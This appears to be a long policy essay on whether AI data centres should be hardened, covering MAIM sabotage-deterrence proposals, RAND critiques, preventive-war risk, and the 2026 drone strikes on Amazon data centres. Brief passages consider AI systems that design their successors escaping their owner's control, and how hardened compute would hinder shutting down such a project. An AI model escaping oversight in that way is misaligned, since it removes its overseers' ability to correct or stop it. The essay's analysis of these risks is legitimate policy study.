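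The prospect of military retaliation, however, did not deter states from attacking, and fear of international condemnation seemed to make no difference. An owner's ability to hit back may still explain restraint, because the study covers only targets that had no nuclear weapons and so can't show whether nuclear retaliation deters. It also counts plans as well as actual attacks. Governments may consider an attack without much regard for its consequences and then drop the idea because of them, and Fuhrmann himself thinks that the likely military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

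Sobek, Foster and Robison looked at armed conflict more broadly, and their results fit the commitment problem well. The closer a state came to getting nuclear weapons, the greater its risk of being attacked, and the risk dropped sharply once it had them. Dangerous neighbours may explain some of this pattern, since they make a country more likely both to want a bomb and to get into fights. The drop is harder to explain that way, because the neighbours are still there after the country has the bomb.

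Preventive conflict is also more likely when the rising state begins much weaker than its rival, according to *Unfair Fights* (Schub, 2017). It is not especially likely when a country overtakes a rival of similar strength, which was long considered the most dangerous case. This pattern makes sense if expected retaliation discourages attacks, since a weak state has less to hit back with. It also suggests that Iran was in a more dangerous position than the Soviet Union had been, regardless of what either buried.

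None of these findings isolates the effect of burial. Iran in 2025 is the best recent test of the wider pattern. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites and might have undiscovered ones. By the time Israel attacked in 2025, the two countries had exchanged direct fire in April and October 2024, so they arguably had the history of direct conflict that they lacked in 2012.

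Their doubts about whether an attack would work are better supported, since the strikes seem to have delayed Iran only briefly, but those doubts didn't prevent the attack. Neither did the prospect of retaliation, which Israel had good reason to expect. Iraq and Syria had not hit back after the raids of 1981 and 2007, but Iran retaliated massively against civilian and strategic targets in Israel, as the BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* describes. The ability to hit back protects a rising state only if the damage would be worse than what its rival fears from the finished project, and a rival that fears for its survival will accept a great deal of damage.

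## The case that hardened compute resembles an enrichment plant

Some AI strategists expect governments to fear for their survival if a rival pulls far enough ahead in AI. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that every great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task. Because each power could expect this, they argued, a bid for dominance would not look worthwhile. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

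Proponents of MAIM think the leading states can already sabotage one another's AI projects, by methods ranging from secret cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They want governments to turn this into a stable system of deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists what that would take, including talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, a set of responses graded from mild to harsh, and ways for rivals to check on each other's projects.

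The threat works only if the projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore think it would be unwise to bury huge data centres, and warn that even rumours of such a plan could raise fears. They want states to agree not to do it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to build nationwide missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state hardens its project and refuses transparency and negotiation, even after rivals have stepped up their interference, the rivals will have "ample confirmation" that its intentions are belligerent. Their warning covers hardening against every kind of sabotage, both cyber and physical.

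MAIM's proponents make the comparison with enrichment themselves. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but they say MAIM resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action preemption, though most strategists would call it prevention. They answer that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war.

The 1972 comparison helps them less than it seems to. The treaty banned a shield over a whole country but let each side defend a field of missile silos, so it allowed some protection for retaliatory forces. It is a precedent for leaving data centres exposed only if data centres are unlike silos, and the case for that rests on four claims:

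- A large enough lead in AI would shift power decisively.
- A state would produce that lead in large data centres.
- A vulnerable project gives its owner a reason to bargain, and hardening takes that reason away.
- A state that hardens its project reveals that it wants to dominate.

### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with the only superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals could counter them. It might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. The state could promise to use its AI peacefully, but they doubt that an American promise, for example, would reassure Russia. Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995.

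Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power this much between nuclear states. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state could escape retaliation only by destroying nearly all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or by building a near-perfect defence against them. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target, so even a very capable AI would have no test data to estimate the chance of success.

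The other side could also make the task harder, even without advanced AI of its own. It could add decoys, choose its moves at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or put missile submarines in large inland lakes such as Lake Baikal. If its enemy built a good missile defence, it could smuggle warheads in another way. Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the US population and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. On this view, even an AI boom that made the United States far richer wouldn't let it conquer North Korea.

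Some critics of MAIM also doubt that any state could get far ahead. Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, argued in 2026 that AI progress is likely to be gradual, and others have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do AI research without human help. If a country reached that point six months before its rival and its research then ran ten times faster, it would have done the equivalent of five years of research at the old pace by the time its rival got there.

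Five years of research wouldn't immediately give the leader five years' worth of new weapons, though. As Fearon says, someone still has to build the factories, settle thousands of design decisions and train armed forces to use the weapons. Those delays would give a rival some time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja also warn of a danger that doesn't depend on the leader's intentions. If AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight, the state that owns them may lose control of those successors, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals. Fearon says he has no considered view on this danger. His argument about retaliation does little to address it, since a nuclear threat can restrain a government but may not restrain an AI system that the government no longer controls.

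Fearon's argument about a well-protected nuclear force is probably the stronger one, but the risk of attack depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs and expectations about AI matter more for deterrence than how close anyone is to building it. The uncertainty Fearon describes should restrain the state that is ahead, because it can't be sure a disarming strike would work, but it is less comforting to the state that is behind, which can't be sure the strike would fail.

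Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has fairly little influence over this, because AI companies can attract investment by making large claims. A rival government may therefore believe in a decisive lead even if Fearon is right.

If nuclear retaliation survives advanced AI, it protects American and Chinese data centres, at least from open attack, much as it protected the Soviet plutonium reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26. Mueller thinks the nuclear arsenals would do much to discourage large-scale attacks on either country's AI industry. He also thinks subtle, limited or ambiguous attacks below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can say in advance where that threshold is. MAIM depends heavily on what states can do below it.

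### Data centres as the place of production

An enrichment plant turns a common material into something a state can use for a bomb. On the MAIM argument, a large data centre plays a similar role in AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. If AI systems take over the research, they will need chips too. The same buildings could then train one model while running the automated researchers that design the next, and a state with more chips could run more of these researchers.

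This makes compute look like centrifuges. Destroying the building would slow the work, whatever its owner intended.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out a weakness in this argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Progress towards it comes partly from better algorithms and better chips, and neither depends on a big cluster of chips in one place. Developers are also learning to spread training over several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to push AI beyond its current limits without large data centres. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI development for a while but probably couldn't stop it for good.

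Much of Iran's enriched uranium seems to have survived the bombing, and a trained model might also survive an attack, because it is a set of numbers that its owner can copy and store elsewhere. An attack during training might destroy months of work if there were no backup, but an attack afterwards would leave any copies intact. The attacker would therefore have to strike early, when it knew least about what the model could do.

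The parallel isn't exact, because uranium needs no more centrifuges once it is pure enough, while a stored model does nothing until someone runs it. Running automated researchers in very large numbers would take a very large number of chips, so an attack on compute could still limit what a state could do with a finished model. The claim that compute is where a state would produce its advantage is strongest for automated research, and weaker for the ideas and finished models that research produces.

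MAIM's defenders can accept that sabotage would only buy time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states agree on something more stable. But if important work spreads across many smaller sites, a promise not to harden a few large ones will reassure rivals less and less.

### Bargaining over a vulnerable project

A vulnerable data centre could help with the commitment problem, because a state that is pulling ahead can leave its rivals able to stop the project, so they don't have to rely on its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt to AI development without a way to detect and stop violations. They expect mutual vulnerability to push rivals towards inspections and enforceable limits, because the alternative is a race that each side treats as a national emergency.

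For a state that is behind, a rival's vulnerability preserves the option to wait. Hardening threatens that option, as Fordow's depth did for Israel.

Some critics doubt that vulnerability would do much to produce a bargain. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in to a threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It could make the riskiest methods less attractive, and the owner would have to spend money on protection that it might have spent on research. This is plausible, but the benefit is much smaller than preventing superintelligence, and the spending on protection would include some of the hardening that MAIM is meant to discourage.

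Another criticism is that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. If the shorter estimate is right, a rival that waited for the research to begin might have no time to act, even if the buildings housing the compute were vulnerable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more serious problem. They expect AI projects to become much better protected against hackers and saboteurs, partly because developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. Rivals could then threaten a project only with missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would be dangerously unstable. A government might wrongly believe that a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. The government might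 then fire on the data centre and risk a nuclear war.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a project has a 40 per cent chance of becoming a bid for dominance, which would do a rival 100 units of harm. Quiet sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of success and would do the rival itself 5 units of harm. A missile strike has an 80 per cent chance of success but would do the rival 60 units of harm, because it could start a war. Assume the rival gets only one attempt.

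| What the rival does | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, and can still use sabotage later | 0.4 × (5 + 0.4 × 100) | 18 |
| Uses sabotage now | 5 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 100) | 21 |
| Waits, and can use only missiles later | 0.4 × (60 + 0.2 × 100) | 32 |
| Waits, and can't attack later | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Fires missiles now | 60 + (0.2 × 0.4 × 100) | 68 |

As long as quiet sabotage remains possible, the rival does best to wait. If cyber hardening is about to rule it out, sabotaging now, at an expected loss of 21, becomes better than waiting with only missiles in reserve, at an expected loss of 32. So cyber hardening may at first bring forward the kind of attack it is meant to prevent. If the rival misses that chance and later sees a bid for dominance, it would rather fire missiles, at an expected loss of 80, than accept a loss of 100.

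If burying the data centre cut the missiles' chance of success below 60 per cent, the rival would no longer gain by firing them, even after the bid began. Physical protection could therefore prevent the missile strike that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. But the rival's expected loss would rise to 40, giving it an even stronger reason to use sabotage before the building is finished.

A state may also become hard to hack without deciding to defy its rivals. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep out thieves and terrorists, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. It would be hard to design a system that keeps all of these out but still lets a determined foreign government in. If better AI also improves cyber defence, a leading project could enter something like Barak's zone of immunity just by improving its AI.

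Different rivals would reach the deadline at different times, as Israel and the United States did over Fordow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if only some states lose the ability to sabotage a project, those states may see few other ways to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

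Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, because they think an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war. They can't say whether deterrence or a race would be more dangerous, and they prefer international agreements to either.

Iran has refused to let inspectors into its bombed sites, which gives some reason to doubt that sabotage leads naturally to inspections. That is only one case, and the hope behind MAIM is that the threat of an attack would be enough. But MAIM also calls for states to make the threat credible by carrying out milder attacks first, and the target might respond to those as Iran has.

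### Hardening as evidence of intent

A state that plans to dominate its rivals has good reason to harden its AI compute. But a peaceful state would do the same if it expected an attack, and Iran gave this reason for building Fordow underground. Since the attacks on Amazon's and Yandex's data centres in 2026, any owner can give a similar reason.

How strongly hardening suggests that a state is seeking dominance depends on how often a peaceful state would also harden. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is seeking dominance. It expects a state seeking dominance to harden its data centres 95 per cent of the time, and a peaceful state to do so 20 per cent of the time if nobody has threatened it and 80 per cent of the time after an attack.

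| | Nobody has threatened the project | Rivals have already attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state seeking dominance hardens | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a peaceful state hardens | 20% | 80% |
| Suspicion before seeing the hardening | 30% | 30% |
| Suspicion after seeing the hardening | 67% | 34% |

When nobody has threatened a state, its decision to harden is fairly strong evidence that its aims are not peaceful. After an attack, hardening is almost no evidence of this, since it raises the probability only from 30 to 34 per cent. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, whose conclusion concerns a state that hardens after rivals have begun to interfere with its project. They treat the earlier interference as strengthening the evidence, but it also gives a peaceful state a good reason to harden.

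They do add a second condition, that the state also refuses transparency and negotiation, which strengthens their case. Suppose a state seeking dominance would refuse 90 per cent of the time and a peaceful state only 10 per cent. Hardening and refusal together would then raise the suspicion to about 82 per cent, even after an attack. If a peaceful state would refuse half the time, the figure is only about 48 per cent.

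The higher rate of refusal is plausible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspectors could learn a country's commercial secrets and military weaknesses from its AI systems. A peaceful government might therefore refuse to admit inspectors. Refusal would be more revealing if rivals had offered inspections that protected that information.

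The case against hardening can be made without this claim about intent. As with Barak's deadline at Fordow, a rival might fear a protected AI project because its owner could change its mind later. This argument is easier to defend than inferring hostility from the hardening itself, but it means that a state with peaceful intentions can't remove the fear by proving them.

Mueller observes that most measures to protect an AI industry add little offensive military power, so he thinks many of them shouldn't make a rival much less secure. The protection itself may add little, but the rock above Fordow had no offensive power either. Israel was worried about what the plant could make while the rock protected it. Mueller's point is therefore more reassuring about ordinary backups and spare capacity than about a deep shelter for a country's most advanced AI project. He also recognises that a state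 can't both protect its AI industry as fully as possible and leave it vulnerable to reassure others.

### How strategists see an attack

Mueller says the race would cause a war only if leaders had a motive to use force and then decided that using it was a good idea. They would be most tempted if they expected defeat in the race to threaten their country's survival and thought an attack could prevent it. They would be more tempted still if the attack had few drawbacks or was easy to deny. Mueller notes that protection does little to discourage an attack with almost no drawbacks for the attacker, who may try it even with a very small chance of success. This is more likely to be true of hacking than of bombing.

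Other considerations make an attack less likely. China's leaders might be content to copy what American companies discover, in which case sabotage would damage something they hope to use. They may also doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company. The American AI industry is too large and varied to cripple easily, and an open attack could start a war with a nuclear power.

Like a state that is behind, a state that already has AGI might attack others, in its case to preserve its lead. Mueller cites *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, for this point. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues also wrote an article that year on six ways AI could cause the next big war, and judged that it probably won't. If they are right, the fear of preventive attack is a reason for states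 to take care in how they protect compute, but a weak reason to expect bombing whenever a state hardens a data center.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has since considered such an attack in some detail. In it, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, examined how AGI might affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He recommended, among other things, that the US government run an exercise to work out at what point and by what means it might step in to keep China from building AGI.

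The options include cyberattacks, physical infiltration and military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But he called military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of the report.

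Stokes doesn't believe that AGI would automatically bring dominance. CNAS says a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes be unworkable. It also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's. Stokes still wants the government to think through an attack, which supports Mueller's view that leaders may consider force without being sure that AI would be decisive.

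It is limited evidence about American policy, because Stokes no longer works in government and recommended an exercise, not a strike. The same report calls for diplomatic channels with China and notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up further talks.

The report shows that the argument for prevention also applies to countries that lead today. The United States leads in AI, but Stokes was considering what it might do if China got to AGI first. CNAS warns that the approach of AGI may be gradual or hard to observe, which would make it difficult to know when to act. Wilkins quotes a remark that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. While that remains true, a government can put off the decision. If China started to move its most important compute underground, American planners would have to ask how much longer they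 could safely wait.

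## The case that hardened compute resembles a silo

A government that has no plans to attack its rival's data centres loses little when the rival puts them underground. Several RAND analysts would like neither the United States nor China to have such plans. They consider threats to sabotage AI projects dangerous in themselves, and see protected compute as one way to reduce that danger.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026) that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", or mutual assured destruction. On his account, the superpowers stayed at peace because each had forces that would survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither could gain by attacking. Under MAIM, by contrast, each side would stay ready to attack the other's AI projects and leave its own exposed.

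Mazarr concedes that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders always saw that a large nuclear strike would be futile. "Always" may be too strong, since both governments kept looking for ways to escape their vulnerability.

### The trouble with a standing threat

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already criticised MAIM in the month it appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that nobody would know when a rival's project had reached the critical moment. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. The three researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM depends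 on states watching each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents admit.

In the 2026 essay, Mazarr also doubts that the threat would work. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The threat might also speed up the race, because a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block an attack.

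The first of these doubts is in some tension with a call for hardening, since there is less need to protect against an attack that is already impractical. But Mazarr is talking about crippling a whole AI industry. Hitting a few of the largest sites, or sabotaging them quietly, would be much easier.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM never relied on retaliation. A state would disrupt a rival's project because the project looked like an imminent threat, without waiting for the rival to attack. The risk of sabotage could deter a government even if nobody identified the saboteur. They regard the parallel with nuclear deterrence as a teaching aid. They also say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards mistaken attacks whether or not anyone adopted MAIM.

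This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM is a faulty copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also means that MAIM's proponents can't cite the Cold War peace as evidence that their scheme would work. The precedent they prefer, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, has so far been much less encouraging.

Their point about mistaken attacks is harder for Mazarr to answer, because governments could still fear a rival's AI project even if they all renounced sabotage. He replies that they have less to fear than MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and thinks many discoveries will take years to become products or weapons. There would then be no single moment when one country was at another's mercy. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts don't expect such a moment soon.

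Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single dramatic threshold appeared, and that what leaders believe matters at least as much as what is true. Clark (2025), discussing Burdette and Demelash's study of preventive attack in *Import AI 430*, notes that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but that keeping them uninformed is not an attractive alternative.

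Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast AI would progress. If automated research could produce an overwhelming lead within months, a country might still lose even if it survived every attack on its data centres. A rival has time to catch up if progress is gradual, and so has much less reason to consider sabotage.

### What the RAND analysts would protect

Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and might work together on shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

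Mazarr's main proposal is to make AI infrastructure resilient by hiding and dispersing parts of it, defending it against physical and cyber attack, hardening it and adding spare capacity. Mazarr also wants the rest of society to prepare, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at working with damaged systems.

Some of these aims conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its posture but to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, and to learn all it can about China's programmes while China presumably conceals its own. Carter's planners added viewing ports to the MX shelters to deal with a similar conflict, but Mazarr, who describes his plan as tentative, offers no equivalent. Still, bad intelligence would do less harm under his plan than under MAIM, because nobody would rely on it to decide when to attack.

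In a related proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for making the American AI ecosystem as a whole more resilient, both to deter conflict over AI and to keep an attack from disrupting American progress. The name recalls the Cold War requirement that American forces be able to ride out a surprise attack. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to help the country avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

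*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) goes into more detail, though it is an unsigned blog review and a weak source. The measures it lists include hardening, redundancy, dispersal, protection for key people, a new agency to speed up the response to AI threats, and a national intelligence centre for AI. The review praises the diagnosis but doubts the remedy, because Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout, and because surviving the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance" if AI systems start improving themselves quickly.

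Countering a rival's new weapons is presumably meant to reduce that second risk, but it could also alarm the rival. Like missile defence in the Cold War, it would reassure the rival only if it left the rival's nuclear deterrent intact.

Mueller had earlier placed protection within a wider scheme, in his 2025 chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He sorts the ways of averting attacks on AI projects into three approaches:

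- "Protect and preempt" makes an attack look unlikely to succeed.
- "Threaten and respond" makes it look too costly.
- "Reassure and reward" makes leaving the project alone look better than attacking it.

Protection doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise. But its owner has to pay most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever remains exposed, such as a chip factory, a power line or the researchers themselves. Mueller's first approach also has an aggressive side, as "preempt" suggests, because a state could protect its projects by destroying the weapons that threaten them. Mueller warns that this could lead to a major war between the United States and China. A government that only added concrete and spare capacity would be following a much safer version of the approach.

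These proposals may well be right, but they are less independent than they look because they come from one small group of analysts. Mueller co-wrote both the 2025 commentary and the Rideout paper, Mazarr co-wrote the commentary, and all of this work came through RAND, where Wohlstetter made the case for protected retaliatory forces in the 1950s.

### How protection is supposed to keep the peace

Their combined argument is that exposed compute invites attack, that protecting it removes the incentive to attack, and that if both sides protect theirs, neither has to hurry.

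The first step is plausible even in wars that aren't fought over AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. In a war over Taiwan, for example, Mueller suggests that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy.

People now publicly discuss attacks on AI itself, too. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, made Stokes's proposed exercise sound like a call for air strikes. A Chinese official who saw it would have good reason to ask how well protected China's data centres were.

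Some invented numbers illustrate the second step. Suppose an attacker would gain 50 units from destroying a rival's compute, but would lose 15 to retaliation and other risks whether or not the attempt succeeds. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the attacker expects a net gain of 25 (0.8 × 50 − 15). If protection cuts the chance to 20 per cent, the attacker expects a net loss of 5. With these numbers, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent.

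Now suppose the attacker gives up 1 to try a deniable cyberattack. The attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 2 per cent, and very few defences can keep the chance that low. Protection is therefore better at discouraging attacks that require a large sacrifice than those that require a small one.

The third step is that protection could remove two reasons to hurry. A government whose project is exposed may rush to finish it before anyone attacks, as Mazarr fears would happen under MAIM. Protection should weaken that motive. A government may also rush to attack because it expects to be attacked, but the comparison with silos is weaker for this second motive.

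Destroying a missile in its silo protects the attacker from that missile. Destroying a data centre usually doesn't protect the attacker, because the victim can still use its missiles and saboteurs against the attacker's own data centres. So two countries with exposed compute would have little of the mutual fear that Schelling described. Each would have a motive to attack preventively, to stop the other from getting stronger, but much less motive to attack preemptively. Hardening data centres would therefore do less for crisis stability than hardening missiles did.

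### A data centre usually can't hit back

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the computers in a data centre that survives an attack are not weapons its owner can fire back. In the 100-missile example, hardening left the owner with 84 missiles to fire at its attacker instead of none.

Mazarr wants to preserve "an ability to retaliate across a wide range of tools", and those tools needn't be in the data centre. The United States and China already have nuclear forces that could retaliate against a large attack. On this view, hardening has to achieve less than it did with missiles, because it only has to make the attack fail, or make failure likely enough that nobody tries.

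Small attacks are harder to deter, since nobody would expect a nuclear war over a damaged cooling system. A government could threaten to damage the attacker's AI industry in return, but Mueller points out that a state losing the race might welcome the exchange, as a chess player would gladly trade a rook for a queen. The government would also struggle to punish a saboteur it couldn't identify.

Hardening may still help by making small attacks inadequate. If one saboteur can stop a project, a rival may hope to escape retaliation, but if stopping it takes a hundred missiles, the rival has to attack openly and risk war. Hardening then complements nuclear forces by pushing the rival towards the kind of attack those forces deter. A sufficiently frightened rival might still launch the larger attack.

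This is a reasonable defence of hardening, but it makes the data centre look less like a silo. A production site whose owner can retaliate from elsewhere is more like Krasnoyarsk-26, the Soviet plutonium plant that deterred an attack without reassuring anyone. The argument also doesn't apply to a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which plans very large data centres and has no nuclear weapons.

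### What would survive an attack

Whether surviving compute is more like a missile or a centrifuge depends on what its owner would do with it.

Hardened compute most resembles a silo when it supports military command, because surviving missiles can't be launched without orders. If commanders came to rely on AI to interpret warnings or direct their forces, protecting the computers that ran it would help protect the ability to retaliate. This is an argument for protecting a modest amount of computing power for inference, preferably on separate military systems, but a weak one for burying a campus that trains the next generation of models.

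Cyber defence is a stronger example, because relying on AI for it could bring back the pressure to strike first. If a country uses AI systems to find intruders and repair its networks, an enemy that destroyed those systems in the first hour could attack everything else more easily. Each side might then want to strike before the other did. Protecting the compute would reduce that temptation.

The same chips could run AI systems that break into an enemy's networks, so a data centre can sometimes be used to retaliate. Like a missile, those systems could also be used first, and a rival would have trouble telling whether a protected data centre was meant for cyber defence or attack.

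Economic recovery is an easier reason to defend for hardening compute. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than the country can guard against the risks. If they are right, losing the compute could interrupt essential services far from the data centre. Keeping those services going mainly protects civilians. It would also help a country keep fighting, but grain stores do that too, and rivals don't bomb them in peacetime.

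The fourth possibility is that the owner would use the surviving compute to continue the race to more advanced AI. This is the least silo-like use. A rival that feared the project before the attack would fear it at least as much afterwards, and the project's owner would now have a grievance.

How much compute has to survive may help to separate these purposes. Suppose a country spreads its compute equally over ten sites, and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one. If essential services can run on any two sites, the attacker must destroy at least nine to stop them, which has about a 38 per cent chance of happening. If hardening cuts the chance of destroying each site to 50 per cent, the chance of stopping essential services falls to about 1 per cent.

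Two sites hold only a fifth of the original compute. That may be enough for hospitals, power companies and military headquarters, but a country with a fifth of its chips would probably fall behind in the AI race. Protecting enough compute for recovery is therefore much cheaper than protecting enough to keep up. The calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, but a shared software flaw could disable all ten sites at once. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that the supply of the best AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

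### The dangerous period before protection is finished

Even if two countries would be safe once both were fully protected, one may attack the other before then if it is about to lose the option to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja say that closing all the current weaknesses would take significant time and effort and would trade off heavily with competitiveness, so the transition could be long.

The RAND analysts can reply that Fordow is a poor guide to hardened compute, because American and Chinese data centres belong to countries that already have nuclear weapons. In the example with both missiles and quiet sabotage, an approaching deadline made early sabotage worthwhile, but not early bombing. Protection spread over hundreds of sites also has no obvious completion date, so it is harder for a government to convince itself that it must act this month.

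The years of construction would probably still bring more hacking and equipment tampering, and some risk that one of these operations would escalate.

Mazarr's promises of restraint are meant to help here, but they would be least convincing when most needed. A government could break its promise in secret, and each side would be improving its defences partly because it doubted the other's word. It would help if both countries improved their defences at about the same pace, but neither could be sure that the other was doing so.

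### Protected, and still racing

If both countries protected their compute, that might prevent attacks without slowing the race to AGI. In a December 2025 newsletter, RAND described the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country pushes ahead because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage.

Suppose each country gets 3 units if both develop AI carefully and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful than if both raced. Protecting their data centres changes none of these payoffs. The threat of sabotage might change them, which is a point in MAIM's favour. If it cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, a country that expected its rival to be careful would do best to be careful too.

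Frelinger and Mueller can say that slowing the race was never their aim. Mazarr's answer is more ambitious: he thinks a resilient country has less to fear from coming second. Suppose the careful country stays secure and gets 2 units instead of 0, while the racer, unable to dominate it, gets 2.5 instead of 4. Being careful is then better for each country whatever the other does. A July 2026 RAND paper lends this some support, arguing that countries that manage AI accidents well could pull ahead later even if they lose the sprint to advanced AI.

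For this to work, a country must be able to withstand what its rival could do with better AI. Secure nuclear forces, good cyber defences and the countermeasures in the Rideout strategy would contribute much more to that than data centres that can survive an attack, which are not enough by themselves. A government that hardened its data centres but neglected these other defences would protect its ability to compete in AI, but it would be no safer if it lost the race.

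Protecting compute would also prevent a rival from disabling an AI project that was about to escape its owner's control, and the owner might be too confident to shut it down or might act too late. Mazarr proposes work on alignment and control, along with preparing society better for accidents. Those measures would also be useful under MAIM, but a country with hardened compute would depend on them more and would need a reliable way to shut down its own data centres.

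## What the 2026 attacks on data centres show about hardening

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned against burying data centres, and in February 2026 Mazarr argued for protecting them. Russia had already hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion, according to a Microsoft report from that June. Iran's attacks, which began on 1 March 2026, were new because they hit sites belonging to a major American cloud company.

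### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that the water used to put out fires caused further damage. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service.

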